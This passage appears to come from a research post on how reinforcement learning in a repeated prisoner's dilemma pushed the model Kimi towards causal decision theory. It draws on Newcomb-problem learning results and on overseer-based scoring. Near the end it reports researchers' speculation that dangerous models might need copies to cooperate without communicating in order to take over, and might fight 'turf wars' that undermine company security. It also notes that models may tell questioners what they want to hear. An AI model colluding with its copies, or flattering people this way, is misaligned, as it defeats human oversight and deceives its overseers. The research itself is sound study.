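Kimi might have become more selfish rather than more causal in its reasoning. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025) trained a language model to maximise its payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and it also behaved more selfishly in other tests, including one where a player decides how much money to share. Selfishness could explain some of Kimi's changed answers, such as those about dealings between several parties. It explains the 7 questions with a predictor less well, since selfish and generous people both have reason to want the million.

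A reader suggested another explanation: a model learns from human writing to associate defecting in a prisoner's dilemma with CDT, so training that reinforces defecting would also reinforce CDT. The change in Kimi's answers would still be real, but it would depend on what philosophers have written about the game, and training on a less famous problem might not have the same effect.

The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They used a very simplified environment, designed partly to make the effect easy to observe, and have no good estimate of how large it would be when training commercial models. Companies are unlikely to train a model on prisoner's dilemmas against itself, but tasks involving many copies of a model could create a similar pressure. That pressure might be much weaker and noisier, though the training could go on for far longer. Developers might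 also find it easy to train away the preference for causal decision theory.

Existing models show little sign of drifting towards CDT. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a post about the models of early 2026, cites a 2024 finding by Oesterheld and colleagues that more capable models were more likely to take one box. When the researchers who trained Kimi asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the correct theory, each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. Someone who helped develop DTBench took this as a sign that companies don't yet do much of the training that would cause such a drift. Others guessed that companies reward whole teams of copies, which would favour cooperation. Models may also give the answer they expect the questioner to want, and people who ask about FDT usually like it.

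### Learning in Newcomb-like environments

The same mechanism appears outside the prisoner's dilemma. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as to its acts. Their example is a self-driving car that tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it will be, so they treat the car the same every day, and the careful days look better because there are fewer accidents. But once careful cars are common, other drivers learn that these cars give way and start to cut them off. Comparing the first car's careful days with its aggressive ones could not have revealed this, because it had the same reputation on both.

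In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes one box but can't foresee how the agent's coin will land. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. That box is worth 10 when full, and the other is always worth 5. Taking one box then earns 10p on average and taking both earns 10p + 5, but the policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

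which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

Bell and colleagues consider learners that estimate the average reward of each act and increasingly take whichever looks better. Suppose such a learner starts by taking one box 90% of the time. It averages 9 when it takes one box and 14 when it takes both, so it shifts towards taking both. By the time it takes one box only 10% of the time, the averages have fallen to 1 and 6, and taking both still looks better. It ends up always taking both and earning 5, when it could have earned 10.

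A policy is *ratifiable* if every act it ever takes is the best one available, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this kind keeps trying every act and its policy settles down, the policy must be ratifiable. In their Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, it is to defect. (A learner that never tries taking both boxes can go on taking one, since it never finds out what it would gain by switching.)

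A ratifiable policy is sometimes the best one. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a man must choose between two cities, and Death waits in the one where he predicts the man will go. If Death can predict the man's policy but not the result of a coin toss, the man's best policy is to choose each city half the time, and this is also the only ratifiable policy. However, a learner that nearly always takes the act with the higher estimated reward can't settle on an even split. Whenever it favours one city, the estimate for the other becomes higher, so it keeps switching between them.

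The proof covers learners that estimate the value of acts. Bell and colleagues postponed analyzing methods that adjust a policy's probabilities directly, such as REINFORCE and the algorithm that trained Kimi. The formula s(a, p) = 2p − a still applies to those methods, because they also compare acts while the policy that produced them stays the same.

Learning from experience can also lead an agent to take one box if the predictor foresees the act itself. One-boxers then do far better, so an agent that repeats whatever has brought the most reward will take one box. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that such a procedure amounts to EDT. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested simple learners on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, and concluded that their choices depend most on what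 developers reward and how.

Runs of a language model are closer to the case that Bell and colleagues describe. The runs share weights, and therefore probabilities, but each samples its words independently. With the weights fixed, one run's cooperation doesn't make another run more likely to cooperate.

Some readers of the note on Kimi pointed out that a developer could make the weights differ instead. A method called *evolution strategies* tests many slightly altered copies of a network and moves the weights towards those that score best. Suppose one copy cooperates 70% of the time and another 80%. If each plays against itself (complete assortment), they earn 0.7 and 0.8, so the algorithm moves towards more cooperation. If they play against each other (no assortment), the first earns 2 × 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.9 and the second 2 × 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6, so the algorithm moves towards less cooperation.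 Another approach is to build agents that evaluate whole policies from the start. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the result by Bell and colleagues as a reason to do this, and implements an agent for simple problems where the environment may depend on the policy.

### When an overseer gives the score

So far the score has come directly from the results of the game. It can also come from an *overseer*, a person or program that looks at what the agent did and estimates how good it was. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that this involves two decision theories. The agent uses one to choose the act that will get the best score, and the overseer uses the other to estimate the value of that act.

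Whether the agent's own decision theory determines its behaviour depends on what the overseer can see. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time. If the overseer sees how much money the agent won and uses that amount as the score, the agent is facing Newcomb's problem, and its own decision theory determines what it does.

But suppose the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took and never learns what was in them. She then has to estimate the winnings. If she uses EDT, she treats the agent's choice as evidence about whether the opaque box was full. If she uses CDT, she gives the box the same chance of being full, say one half, whatever the agent chose.

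| Overseer's method | Score for one box | Score for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| **CDT** | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The agent's act causes the overseer to give one score or the other, so an agent that wants a high score will choose the act with the higher score, whether it follows CDT or EDT. An overseer who believes in CDT agrees that an agent who took one box has probably won the million, so the accurate score is $900,000. But if she gives accurate scores, she will get an agent that takes one box, which she thinks is a mistake. To get an agent that takes both, she has to give scores that she knows are poor estimates.

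Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and a decision theory, and he doesn't address how it learned them. His argument is still relevant to language models, since developers often train them on the judgments of a second network. If such a network reads a run in which Kimi held its price and infers that the other copy probably did too, it might give that run a high score. Kimi could then learn to cooperate without anyone rewarding the group.

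### Whether Kimi became more rational

Kimi's final policy would earn more than its original one against any fixed opponent, so Kimi improved by the score used in its training. However, the final policy earns less than the original when the opponent uses the same policy. Neither score shows whether Kimi became more rational, because that depends on how well its choices serve its own goals, if it has any.

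If Kimi wants to maximize the total points of all its copies, it became less rational, because defecting is then a mistake even under causal decision theory. A copy that cooperates loses 1 point and gives another copy 2, which raises the total by 1 whatever the other copy does.

If each run values only its own points, CDT recommends defecting, while EDT's advice depends on what Kimi knows about its own habits. If Kimi knows that it cooperates 75% of the time, EDT also recommends defecting, as it does for an animal that can feel its own inclination. If Kimi instead considers every probability of cooperating from 0 to 1 equally likely, then cooperating should raise its estimate of that probability from ½ to ⅔, and defecting should lower it to ⅓. Cooperating is then worth 2 × ⅔ − 1 = ⅓ and defecting 2 × ⅓ = ⅔, so EDT still recommends defecting.

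EDT recommends cooperating only when Kimi is confident that its copies mostly make the same choice but is unsure which choice that is. If Kimi thinks it is equally likely to be an agent that cooperates 10% of the time or one that cooperates 90% of the time, then its copy will cooperate with probability 0.82 if Kimi cooperates and 0.18 if Kimi defects. Cooperating is then worth 0.64 and defecting 0.36. Cooperating is better only if the difference between the two probabilities exceeds ½, which is the same condition as in Hamilton's rule.

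A run that defects in training has not necessarily adopted CDT. Several readers of the note who prefer FDT thought that it would also recommend defecting under this scoring. One possible reason is that a run's only goal may be to score above its group's average. If all the copies make the same choice, each scores exactly the average, so by that measure mutual cooperation is no better than mutual defection.

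The experiment does support the claim that training fitted Kimi to the single run, the unit that received the score. Kimi's new sympathy for CDT also came from this scoring. The scores contained no argument about which theory is correct, and a developer who gave every run its group's average would have pushed Kimi towards cooperation. CDT may still be the right theory, but Kimi's support for it is no evidence of that. Crediting Kimi with an insight because training favoured the matching behaviour would be a locus shift. It would be useful to train another copy of Kimi on the same 32 prompts with shared scores and see whether it came to favour EDT or FDT.

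Kimi's opinions may also be too unsettled to count as a decision theory. When the researchers asked whether cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin is irrational, it answered "yes" 0 out of 20 times before training and 18 out of 20 times afterwards. But when they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered "no" all 20 times both before and after training, and seemed to persuade itself that cooperation is rational.

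The policy that earns the most points may not be the one a developer should want. The researchers suggest that dangerous models might find it harder to take over if they followed CDT, since some plans require copies to cooperate without communicating. They also suggest that such models might be more likely to fight "turf wars" with one another, which could undermine a company's internal security.

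One reader asked whether Kimi would return to its old view if told how it had been trained. Stanovich wants people to examine their goals this way, wherever the goals came from. If Kimi changed its answer, it might be correcting for an influence it had no reason to trust, or it might only have guessed from the question what the questioner wanted to hear.
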